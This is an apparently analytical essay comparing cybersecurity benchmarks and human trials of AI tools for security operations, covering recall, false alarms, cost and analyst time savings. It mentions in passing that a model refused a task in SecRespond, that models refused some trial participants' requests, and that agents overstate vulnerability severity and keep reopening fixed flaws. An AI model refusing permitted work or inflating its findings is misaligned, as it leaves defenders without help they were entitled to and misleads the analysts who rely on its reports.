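*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents on threat hunting. The agent searches a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no question or alert to start from, and submits the exact times of the malicious events.

The attacks come from public recordings of 106 attack procedures. Software combines the recordings into longer campaigns, shifts the dates and changes the names, which makes it harder for a model to recognize a recording from its training data. A program checks the times the agent submits against an answer key based on Sigma rules. If no rule covers a malicious event, an agent would presumably get no credit for finding it.

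To pass, a model must find at least 50% of the events for every tactic, or type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer. A model that found 90% of the events for twelve tactics but 40% for the thirteenth would fail. This rule is sensible for a system that works without supervision, because a high average could hide a type of attack the system usually misses. But the rule doesn't limit false alarms.

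None of the five models in the paper passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached 50% recall on five of 13 tactics. The other four did not reach 50% on any tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger set of results from the same benchmark, with 11 models and more than 880 runs. No model passed in that set either.

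Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. This figure and the 3.8% could both be true if a few tactics account for most of the events. Suppose one tactic has 2 events and another has 98, and a model finds 1 of the first and 3 of the second. Its average recall per tactic is about 27%, but it finds only 4% of all events. Simbian's announcement doesn't explain the difference, so anyone quoting either figure should include its unit.

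Simbian sells security agents and argues that language models need a sophisticated harness like the one it offers, so low scores for models without one are good for its business. The scores could still be correct, and the effect of written procedures in SecRespond is some reason to believe that the harness matters. Simbian says its own techniques reach 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but the announcement doesn't give their score on the benchmark.

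These four tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The scores are useful for comparing the benchmarks, but they don't show what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

### SOC-bench and its five principles

None of the four benchmarks measures how long an attack would last. The agents work on recorded logs or copied disks, so nothing they do can stop an attacker. SecRespond asks for a cleanup plan, but the judges only read it.

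*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOC-bench, a test that comes closer to measuring time. It is still a design, with no published model scores. It would reproduce the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, and give AI agents five connected jobs: detect the attack early, examine the damaged files, work out what data the attackers stole, identify the attackers and their methods, and recommend how to contain them.

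In the first job, the agents receive new telemetry in stages of, for example, 30 minutes. At each stage they must decide whether they are seeing isolated oddities or a coordinated attack on many computers, and cite the log entries that support the decision. The data include help desk messages from staff who cannot open their files, but these messages usually arrive later than the telemetry. A cautious system could wait for them before raising an alarm. The stage when it first answered correctly would show roughly how long detection took, though Cai and colleagues do not score speed within a stage.

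They base the design on five principles:

1. The benchmark should reproduce incident response as it is now, using a real past attack and common types of data, except that people only supervise.
2. It should give no hints about how the jobs depend on each other.
3. AI systems may work differently from people, so only the outcome should count.
4. The data should be as flawed as in a real SOC, with late, false and missing alerts.
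5. The design should not depend on what AI systems can currently do.

Four of the principles serve the criterion of real-world savings, at least indirectly. A system that does well with real data, missing alerts and no hints is more likely to be useful in a SOC than one that does well on tidy questions. Cai and colleagues expect excellent performance on SOC-bench to carry over to real operations, but they have not tested this. They also limit people to supervising, although they acknowledge that SOCs now mostly use AI as a tool for analysts. A test of autonomous teams would not show how much time such a tool saves.

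The outcome principle makes grading easier to automate. A program can compare "coordinated attack" with the answer key and check that the cited log entries exist, without judging how the agents reached their answer. CTI-REALM breaks this principle by giving 35% of its points for method. But developers learn less about why an agent failed when only outcomes are graded, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues give credit for intermediate steps. SOC-bench also requires short written explanations and summaries, which would be harder to grade with a simple program.

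The first principle makes it harder to meet the criterion of having enough questions, because faithfully copying one company's incident takes a lot of work and yields only one attack. It also risks contamination, since models' training data probably includes a great deal about Colonial Pipeline. Cai and colleagues want AI systems to know no more about the attacker than the human team did at the time, but this is hard to ensure with a famous attack.

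### What realism costs

Benchmarks of whole investigations have few independent scenarios, even when they have many scores.

| Benchmark | Separate scenarios | What the grader scores | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | 8 attacks | 589 answers | GPT-4o |
| CTI-REALM | 50 tasks | 50 rules, plus the steps leading to them | Code and GPT-5-Mini |
| SecRespond | 10 computers | 280 checkpoints | Three LLM judges |
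| Cyber Defense Benchmark | 26 campaigns | Times of malicious events | Code |
| SOC-bench (planned) | 1 attack | Outcomes of 5 jobs | Comparison with the known facts |

The 589 answers in ExCyTIn-Bench provide less evidence than answers to 589 unrelated questions would, because a model that misunderstands one log table may get every question that depends on it wrong. More scenarios would help, but building one takes far more work than writing another exam question about an existing report. Each SecRespond computer went through a 12-stage process in which people checked the attack plan, the attack software, the alerts and the final result.

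Running the tests is also more expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 472,000 tokens per CTI-REALM task, or 24 million for all 50. The software also needs upkeep. According to Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the documentation for a public version of the test, its maintainers corrected the scoring code twice between April and June 2026. They also reorganized the log database, which cut the running time from hours to minutes.

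Grading gets harder as the answers become more realistic. SecRespond requires the kind of report a SOC would want, which only people or language models can grade. Wu and colleagues asked for single facts that a program could have matched, but they graded with GPT-4o because models did not always follow the answer format. Inspect Evals checked 20 answers from CTI-REALM and found that the LLM judge's grades matched people's closely on the quality of Sigma rules but much less closely on the choice of threat reports.

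The Cyber Defense Benchmark avoids most of this problem by leaving the search open, which keeps the task demanding, and restricting the answer to a list of times, which makes it easy to grade. But a list of times doesn't show how the attacker got in or which computers to disconnect, and a SOC needs to know both.

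## The case for scoring cost, coverage and false alarms

The pass rule in the Cyber Defense Benchmark sets a minimum for recall but no limit on false alarms, so in principle a model could pass while giving analysts thousands of harmless events to check. Some researchers and security companies argue that any single success rate leaves out costs of this kind. They think a benchmark should report computing costs, missed attacks and false alarms, because defenders pay for all three.

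### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

Suppose the freight company's monitoring raises 10,000 alerts and 1% of them are real attacks. An AI system that flags suspected attacks catches 90% of the real ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts (its false-positive rate).

| | All alerts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
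| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged alerts are real, so precision is about 15%. Accuracy is a worthless measure here, because the system classifies about 95% of all alerts correctly, while one that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99%.

At ten minutes each, the flagged alerts take 97.5 hours to check, and checking false alarms takes 82.5 of those hours. Checking all 10,000 would take 1,667 hours, so the system is still useful, but its low precision makes it much less useful than "90% of attacks found" suggests.

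If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of alerts that are real, then:

Precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate affects precision more than recall does. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would lift it to 48%.

The share of real cases in a benchmark has as large an effect. If half the alerts in a test were real, the same system would have a precision of 95%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) gives an example from code security, where models judge pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one safe. Flagging every function in such a test gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.667. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, scored 0.664, although it called both functions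 vulnerable in 98.9% of pairs and told them apart in only 0.4%. A larger model from the same family told 14.2% of pairs apart but scored only 0.393, because it flagged less.

Checking an AI tool's results can also cost far more than producing them. Smith (2026), in *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*, cites figures from the security company Contrast Security showing that scanning two million lines of code with an AI tool cost about $315, while triaging the results cost $128,000. Contrast Security produced these figures itself and sells products in this market, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

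### dfbench

The security company depthfirst built its benchmark, dfbench, around these costs. The agents look for vulnerabilities in source code, which differs from sorting alerts but has the same problem of rare flaws and many false reports. According to depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), the team started with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source projects and reconstructed the code as it was when it contained them. The benchmark has 253 examples with 910 vulnerabilities, an average of 3.6 per example. The median code repository has 2,169 files.

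One example covers three repositories of Rancher, a program for managing groups of computers. The first repository leaves a web address open to people who haven't logged in, the second allows updates through that address, and the third contains an update function that calls itself until the service crashes. An agent has to connect all three to see the danger. dfbench counts them as one vulnerability.

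The agents have no network access and cannot see later versions of the code. depthfirst keeps the examples private and removed any in which a model cited a vulnerability's public ID number or named the flaw without opening the file that caused it. These are good precautions against contamination, but keeping the examples private also prevents outsiders from checking them.

The benchmark has separate tasks because a model can be good at one and poor at another:

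- Detection measures recall of the known vulnerabilities.
- Validation measures precision. It uses only 27 of the examples, a small sample.
- Differential analysis tests whether an agent can update an earlier scan after the code changes. The agent receives a list of known vulnerabilities in an old version, and must work out which ones remain and which are gone, and find new ones. The score is the average recall for the three groups. An agent that got 80% of the remaining flaws, 30% of the closed ones and 40% of the new ones would score 50%.

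depthfirst also plots results against cost per task, on an axis that runs from $0.30 to $100. GPT 5.6 Luna stood out as very cheap for its quality, and Grok 4.5 fell in the middle on both cost and performance. A chart like this lets a buyer see what extra recall costs, which a ranking by recall alone doesn't.

Across models, higher recall went with lower precision because the stronger models reported more findings. GPT 5.6 Sol kept writing down possible flaws and returning to uncertain parts of the code, while Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas. Many of the extra findings were plausible from the code alone, but they required unlikely conditions or had little effect.

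In one case, an agent correctly noticed that a web program kept saved pages in a store shared across the whole process. After finding a test that ran two applications in one process, it reported that one could serve the other's saved pages. The agent never showed that this crossed a real security boundary, and the report was a false positive.

Longer reasoning also lowered scores on differential analysis. When agents examined vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, the extra reasoning led them to conclude that something was still wrong. A team using such an agent would keep reopening completed fixes.

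depthfirst sells security agents, and its own model, dfs-large1, is in the comparison. The company therefore controls the questions, the default harness and one of the competitors. That is a reason for caution about dfs-large1's rank, but less so about the link between recall and precision, which doesn't obviously favor any product.

### Estimating precision from quiet files

Precision is hard to measure in real code because nobody knows every flaw. If an agent reports something that isn't on the list of known vulnerabilities, it could be a false alarm or a discovery. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, also covers Contrast Security's findings. The 5% agreement in the headline suggests the problem is serious, because either most of the findings were false, or the tools found different real flaws and any one list is very incomplete.

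depthfirst deals with this by choosing files that are unlikely to hide anything else. It assumes that once someone has reported a vulnerability in a popular project, attackers and bounty hunters will search the same file for more. If nine months pass after the fix with no further report and no change to the file, the file is probably clean. The project must also have at least 10,000 stars, the bookmarks that users give a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Any other vulnerability an agent reports in that file then counts as a false positive, unless a reviewer has confirmed it.

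To support the assumption, the company collected 11,965 disclosed vulnerabilities and 425 later ones found in the same files. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates how long something lasts when some cases are still unresolved at the end of the study. Let π be the share of files that contained another flaw when the first was fixed, and S(t) the share with no further report after t days. Files without another flaw always stay quiet, so:

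Share of quiet files that hide a flaw = 1 − (1 − π) / S(t)

S(t) comes from the data, but depthfirst assumes that π is 10% and argues that the exact value doesn't matter because the risk falls over time whatever π is. The risk does fall for any π, but its level depends on π, and that level determines how many real discoveries the benchmark will mark as false.

The company's estimate for the most popular projects falls below 2% after roughly 500 quiet days. If π is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 files contain another hidden flaw. An estimate of 2% implies that reports have revealed about 82 of them, leaving 18 among the 918 quiet files. But if π were 20%, 200 files would contain a hidden flaw, and the same 82 reports would leave 118 among the 918, or about 13%. The disclosure records alone don't show which π is correct. The estimated risk is also still above 2% at the nine-month threshold, which comes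 well before 500 days.

If people rarely find a certain kind of flaw, a lack of reports is weaker evidence that the code is free of it. A subtle vulnerability might survive years of human searching until a stronger AI model spots it, and the benchmark would then penalize the model by counting a real discovery as a false alarm. This could also make the link between high recall and low precision look stronger than it is, since the strongest models are the most likely to make such discoveries.

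Human review supports the method better than the survival analysis does. During the first few agent runs, depthfirst's researchers examined every finding that wasn't on the list of known vulnerabilities, traced the attack path and checked whether the project would treat the finding as a security problem. Correcting the list changed precision by less than 5%, and further rounds found no more real vulnerabilities. The reviewers worked for depthfirst, and the company doesn't say how many findings they examined, but their review is still direct evidence that the list was nearly complete for the models they ran.

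A more serious problem is that the precision score ignores findings in every other file. An agent that reports one real flaw and one false one in the chosen file scores 50%, even if it also reports thirty false ones elsewhere. The chosen file always contains a real vulnerability, while most of the 2,169 files in a typical repository probably contain none. Precision is likely to be much lower where real vulnerabilities are rarer, as with the 10,000 alerts. depthfirst calls its estimate a reasonable lower bound, which may be right for the chosen files but not for a whole audit.

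### Other ways to count false alarms

The cloud company AWS avoids the problem by writing code that it already knows to be vulnerable or safe. AWS's *The state of AI for security* justifies such a test by arguing that a fast tool with too many false alarms saves no time. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Deception Benchmark has 14,822 samples, 9,695 of which are scored. In 6,988 of the scored samples, a small change in the code separates a vulnerable version from a safe one. In the other 2,707, whether the code is vulnerable depends on its surroundings. For example, the code might let an attacker make a server send requests to private systems, but a network rule blocks those requests.

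AWS rewrote samples that models classified correctly and left out any that stayed easy. The benchmark is therefore good at exposing models that react to suspicious patterns, but models probably have higher false-positive rates on it than on ordinary code. Models also have to answer in a single pass. AWS's researchers argue that a multi-step harness would mask whether the model understands the code. A single-pass score is less relevant to a buyer who will use a harness.

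Another method is to have outsiders confirm the vulnerabilities that models report. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) uses it to compare 24 model configurations on real code. Their false-report rates ranged from 5.5% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for MiniMax-M3, and the lowest cost per vulnerability was about $0.10. Feedback from the projects' maintainers also showed that models usually overstated the severity of flaws, which a count of true and false reports would miss. This is probably the most realistic of the three measures of precision, but the grading is not automated and depends on people having time to respond.

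### What an investigation costs

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, return to the question of cost in the SOC. They compared the hacking challenges in Cybench with Boss of the SOC version 1 (BOTS), a public contest from Splunk, which makes log-search software. BOTS has 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company. Agents search the logs and can also look up who owned an internet address or search the web. A correct answer earns points, minus a deduction for any hints revealed after wrong answers.

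The researchers ran each question three times, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. They counted the model's tokens and charged for outside services, such as $1.29 for a full ownership history.

| Model | Share of BOTS points | Total cost | Tool calls | Share of points from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $28.80 | 603 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $33.66 | 1,567 | 18.4% |
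| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $44.29 | 1,357 | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $32.04 | 309 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $56.42 | 1,481 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $43.50 | 4,450 | Not reported |

The best model was also the cheapest of these. DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than seven times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost more in total, so a low price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an investigation.

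More money helped much less on defense than on offense. When Kassianik and colleagues compared a limit of $0.80 per attempt with the full budget, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 55.6% to 74.4% on Cybench but only from 91.3% to 93.9% on BOTS. A separate run that doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20 raised its BOTS score by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9. The researchers suggest that extra spending on BOTS often buys more searches after the agent has missed the important evidence. Part of the difference may also be that a model with 91% of the points has little left to gain.

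They also calculate a cost per 1,000 points, which is $2.98 for Claude Opus 4.8. That seems about three times too high, because the cost totals appear to cover all three attempts while the points are an average for one. If the totals covered only one attempt, the model's $94.58 on Cybench, where the tools were free, would come to $2.43 for each of the 39 challenges, above the $2.10 limit. This doesn't affect the ranking, because every model had three attempts.

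The last column of the table shows a contamination test in which the models had no logs and no tools. Three of them still earned half the points or more, so they may have seen the answers in training. BOTS is public and dates from 2017. A fresh investigation could produce a different ranking, and Kassianik and colleagues say that BOTS is not a clean leaderboard. Results also shifted between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although the researchers don't attribute the whole drop to that.

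The largest omission from these costs is the time analysts spend reviewing an agent's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $0.31 per attempt, which would pay for 19 seconds of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. GPT-5.5 cost $0.61, or 36 seconds. If one model's answers took a minute longer to check than the other's, the extra $1 of analyst time would outweigh the $0.30 difference in computing cost. Computing cost matters more when an agent investigates every alert. At $0.31 each, 10,000 alerts would cost $3,100, compared with $5,850 for an analyst to check the 585 that the system in the earlier example flagged.

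### The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, launched its Cyber Index in September to help organizations choose models for security work. The index combines three benchmarks, all based on source code.

| Benchmark | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Find a vulnerability in a described area of a real repository and repair it without breaking anything, in 120 private tasks |
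| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Find vulnerabilities that experts have verified |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | University of California, Berkeley | Find, reproduce and repair memory errors in 131 projects |

The index plots each score against cost per task, both overall and for each benchmark. It also shows safety blocks separately from successes, so a SOC manager could see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because its developer's safeguards stopped it. This distinction would have helped in interpreting Claude Opus 4.7's refusal in SecRespond.

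The index is less informative about false alarms. A list of verified findings shows what a model missed, but it can't be used to tell whether an additional finding is false or new. The index also omits the SOC's daily work of sorting alerts and investigating attacks, though Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response.

Two of the companies that supply the tests have a stake in the field. Vercel makes *deepsec*, a harness for finding vulnerabilities, and Collinear AI develops CWE-bench. Having a separate company run the tests is better than letting vendors grade themselves, although a supplier that knows the private questions could still have an advantage. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* describes CyberGym-E2E as far more representative of security teams' work than the older test, but notes its limited range of programming languages and flaws. The tests also change quickly.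 *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a new version of CWE-bench less than six weeks after the index launched, so anyone comparing scores over time needs to know which version produced each score.

### CrowdStrike's proposals

CrowdStrike helped build CyberSOCEval, an exam scored mainly on accuracy, but now argues in *Benchmaxxing* (2026) that leaderboards downplay cost and time and rarely report the harm mistakes cause. The company says its internal evaluations also measure cost, latency (how long the system takes), stealth and completeness.

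Latency matters because attackers are spreading faster from the first computer they enter. An agent that identifies the freight company's infected server after six hours is less useful than one that does so in ten minutes, but both would get full marks for accuracy. Completeness matters because an average can hide a dangerous gap. A system might score 97% but miss flaws in the other 3% that an attacker can combine.

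CrowdStrike also objects to scores that count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds and that set no limit on spending. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the task at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, but a SOC that runs it once has an 80% chance of failure.

CrowdStrike also wants evaluations that cover the tasks that take up security teams' time, use real telemetry and fit the individual customer. Its *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches. The rest began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords or deceptive emails. This is a fair criticism of dfbench and the Cyber Index as guides to defense in general, since both only test work on code.

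Real telemetry from many customers is also something CrowdStrike has and AI developers mostly lack, as the company itself points out. It doesn't publish scores from its internal evaluations alongside these proposals, so buyers can't confirm that those evaluations predict anything better than a public benchmark does. The proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly the company's own experience.

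### Choosing without a single ranking

Reporting several scores may leave no overall winner, which deprives developers of a clear target and lets every vendor advertise the measure on which its product comes first. But buyers have different costs, so a single ranking would be wrong for many of them. CrowdStrike makes this argument about banks and hospitals, which face different attackers. It applies equally to two companies that face the same attackers but have different numbers of staff.

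Suppose the freight company can choose between the system from the earlier example and a more cautious one. Each would sort the same 10,000 alerts.

| | Broad system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Alerts flagged | 585 | 169 |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 30 |
| Time to check flagged alerts | 97.5 hours | 28 hours |

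The broad system finds 20 more attacks but requires about 69 more hours of checking, or 3.5 hours per extra attack. If the company has the staff, the broad system is clearly the better choice, because a break-in to the billing system would cost far more than 3.5 hours of an analyst's time. But a team with only 30 hours could check about 180 of the broad system's alerts and, taking them in random order, would find about 28 attacks. The same team could check every alert from the cautious system and find 70.

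The F1 score would rank the cautious system first for everyone, at 0.52 against 0.26. It is a single number, but it doesn't reflect staffing or the cost of a missed attack.

Putting a price on missed attacks is difficult. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the rewards that organizations had paid for reports of 40 vulnerabilities, which ranged from $10 to $30,485. A plain success rate would count all 40 equally. But a reward measures what an organization would pay to learn about a flaw, and the damage from an attack could be many times larger.

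Buyers can sometimes use several scores without settling these prices first. In the BOTS results, DeepSeek v4 Pro earned fewer points than Claude Opus 4.8 and cost two and a half times as much, so no weighting of those two measures would favor it. For models that can't be ruled out this way, a benchmark could publish recall, false alarms, time and cost separately and let each buyer enter its own staffing and losses. If the benchmark's developers also want a headline score, they should fix the weights before they see the results, so that no vendor's model can influence the choice.

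## The case for timing analysts with and without AI

Kassianik and colleagues could calculate the cost of every token a model used in an investigation, but not the cost of the time an analyst would spend checking its answers. That time depends on the analyst as well as the model. Some researchers therefore see efficiency as a property of people using a tool, so it has to be measured on people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study from the research institute RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators make studies of people using AI a standard part of assessing AI for cybersecurity.

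A good study of this kind is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns analysts to work with the AI tool or without it, as the control group. If the freight company let its analysts choose, the most eager might pick the tool, and they might have been faster anyway. If a coin toss decides, the two groups differ in skill and experience only by luck. Any gap in their results too large to be luck is then due to the tool.

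Timing analysts is of little use without also measuring their accuracy. Suppose analysts with the tool take 40 minutes per case and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while analysts without it take 35 minutes and are right 60% of the time, because many give up early. Analysts with the tool need about 44 minutes of work for each correct conclusion, compared with 58 for those without it, even though they spend five minutes longer on each case.

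### Security Copilot with novices and professionals

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams. Microsoft ran and paid for both. The first had 149 novices and the second had 147 professionals from a staffing agency. Everyone worked in Microsoft's security software on two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one with fraud through a hijacked email account. A randomly chosen half had Copilot. Participants summarized an incident in writing and answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

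On the multiple-choice questions, professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 and those without it scored 9.07, a difference of 7%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Novices gained much more, scoring 9.67 with Copilot and 7.15 without.

To compare speed fairly, Edelman and colleagues estimated how working time rose with accuracy in the control group. They then predicted how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, and compared that with the Copilot group's actual time.

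| Task | Time saved, professionals | p | Time saved, novices | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing the incident | 46.2% | <0.01 | 28.5% | 0.07 |
| Questions about the incident | 20.5% | 0.01 | 16.7% | 0.04 |
| Questions about scripts | 10.1% | 0.15 | 22.0% | 0.01 |
| Questions about the response | −26.3% | <0.01 | 19.2% | 0.11 |
| Overall | 23.1% | <0.01 | 25.9% | <0.01 |

Professionals were slower with Copilot on the response questions. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because the task was the shortest and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the slowdown.

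The adjustment for accuracy could overestimate or underestimate the time for a given accuracy. Nobody assigned members of the control group to work for longer or shorter times, so those who took longer may have been more careful people.

The largest saving, on the written summaries, is also the least convincing. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary. A language model then counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, but it wasn't told to look for unsupported claims. Among participants without Copilot, novices scored higher than professionals (5.9 facts against 4.7), which suggests the count doesn't measure what experienced analysts think a summary needs.

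Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched Copilot's features and that the professionals had none of their usual tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, classes the work as an unblinded vendor evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. The overall saving of about a quarter is still evidence that an AI tool can save analysts time, and none of the exams or simulated investigations provide such evidence.

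### Agents that do part of the job

Microsoft later tested agents that do more of the work themselves. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each classify 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The control group saw the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspected attacks first. A third saw the emails in the same order as the second without knowing an agent had chosen it.

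Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. He calculated this for a workflow in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless without an analyst seeing it. In the experiment itself, analysts with the agent reviewed the whole queue and took only 11% less time per email than the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

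Most of the 6.5-fold gain comes from giving analysts fewer emails to review. Only 11 of the 93 emails in the collection were malicious, so removing all the harmless ones would raise the number of attacks found per email about 8.5 times, even if analysts worked as before. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to closing emails automatically. A benchmark could measure most of that benefit without analysts, by checking how accurately the agent sorts emails. The agent made no mistakes on this collection, but Bono's estimate falls to 3.1 times if precision and recall are 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious.

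Measuring overreliance required analysts. Bono planted false verdicts, including some that called a malicious email harmless. Analysts who saw such a verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. He concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, so the agent may as well close them. But the company would then miss every attack the agent wrongly cleared, instead of 46% of them.

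Bono also concludes that the time savings did not reduce protection. When he assumed an agent with 80% precision and recall, average recall was 70% with the agent and 79% without it. Adjusting for experience cut the gap to about 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The lack of significance doesn't show that recall held steady, and the remaining gap is larger than the 3-point change Bono gave as an example of an acceptable one. In a product announcement, Microsoft (2026) attributed the trial's accuracy figure to "independent" studies, although Bono works for Microsoft.

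*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), another Microsoft study, tested 162 freelance administrators who manage the rules for who can log in to what. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate and took 35% less time, or 43% less after adjusting for accuracy. Both groups could use any other AI tools, so the trial measured what the agent added to those tools. This is closer to the choice a buyer faces than a comparison with no AI.

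The largest gain was in spotting missing security rules. The average F1 score rose 204%, from 0.15 to 0.46, but 0.46 is still poor.

### Real incidents and a vendor's partner

These trials all used artificial settings, but *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) studied 95,522 real incidents. It compared 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. It calculated how much each group's time to resolve an incident changed after the adoption date, then subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that altered both groups equally, such as a wave of easier attacks.

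Compared with the other organizations, adopters took about 3% longer in the first month, 13% less time in the second and 30% less from the third month on. Only the last result was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.0487). Given its standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half.

Organizations chose for themselves whether to adopt Copilot, so a company with a bigger security budget might have bought it and hired more analysts at the same time, as Bono and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the organizations with the most to gain were probably the most likely to buy it. They measured the time between opening and closing an incident, which can include hours when nobody was working on it. The study has the advantage of real analysts using their usual tools, but Microsoft was again evaluating its own product.

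The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts investigating simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI's investigation tool. Those with the tool finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, produced the study with Dropzone AI.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the tool and 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% and 81% in the other. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%, which don't match the 22% to 29%. Dropzone AI's page about the study, *Beyond the Hype*, describes the 22% to 29% as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so it is probably only one part of the overall result. The page gives the number of analysts as 148. It also promises "No vendor spin", although Dropzone AI is the tool's vendor.

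### Hackers and reverse engineers

Studies outside the SOC have mostly found smaller gains, at least for experts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark from Meta, included an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise without a language model, then an hour on a different exercise with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

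Everyone used the model second, so this was not a randomized comparison. Practice in the first hour could have improved the results with the model, and time pressure in the second could have worsened them. Results also varied so much between people that the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model was useless, but it is some evidence against a dramatic benefit. SentinelLABS considers it the closest CyberSecEval 3 came to showing real-world value, but too expensive to reproduce at scale.

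Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 157 people, commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, which slowed them down.

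Novices who completed an exercise were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI changed who finished, the two sets of finishers are not comparable, even though the original groups were random. The speed difference was also not statistically significant.

Reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, is closer to a defender's job because malware analysts do it. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues studied 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person worked on two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists GPT-4o as the default model.

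AI help roughly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and findings the AI made up sometimes misled them, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities. An exam gives each model one score, but a model's value to a SOC may depend heavily on how experienced the SOC's analysts are.

Competitions provide more data but weaker comparisons. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from Hack The Box, the company that hosted Meta's exercises. At its November 2025 contest, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The only team to finish all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best AI-assisted team finished 32.

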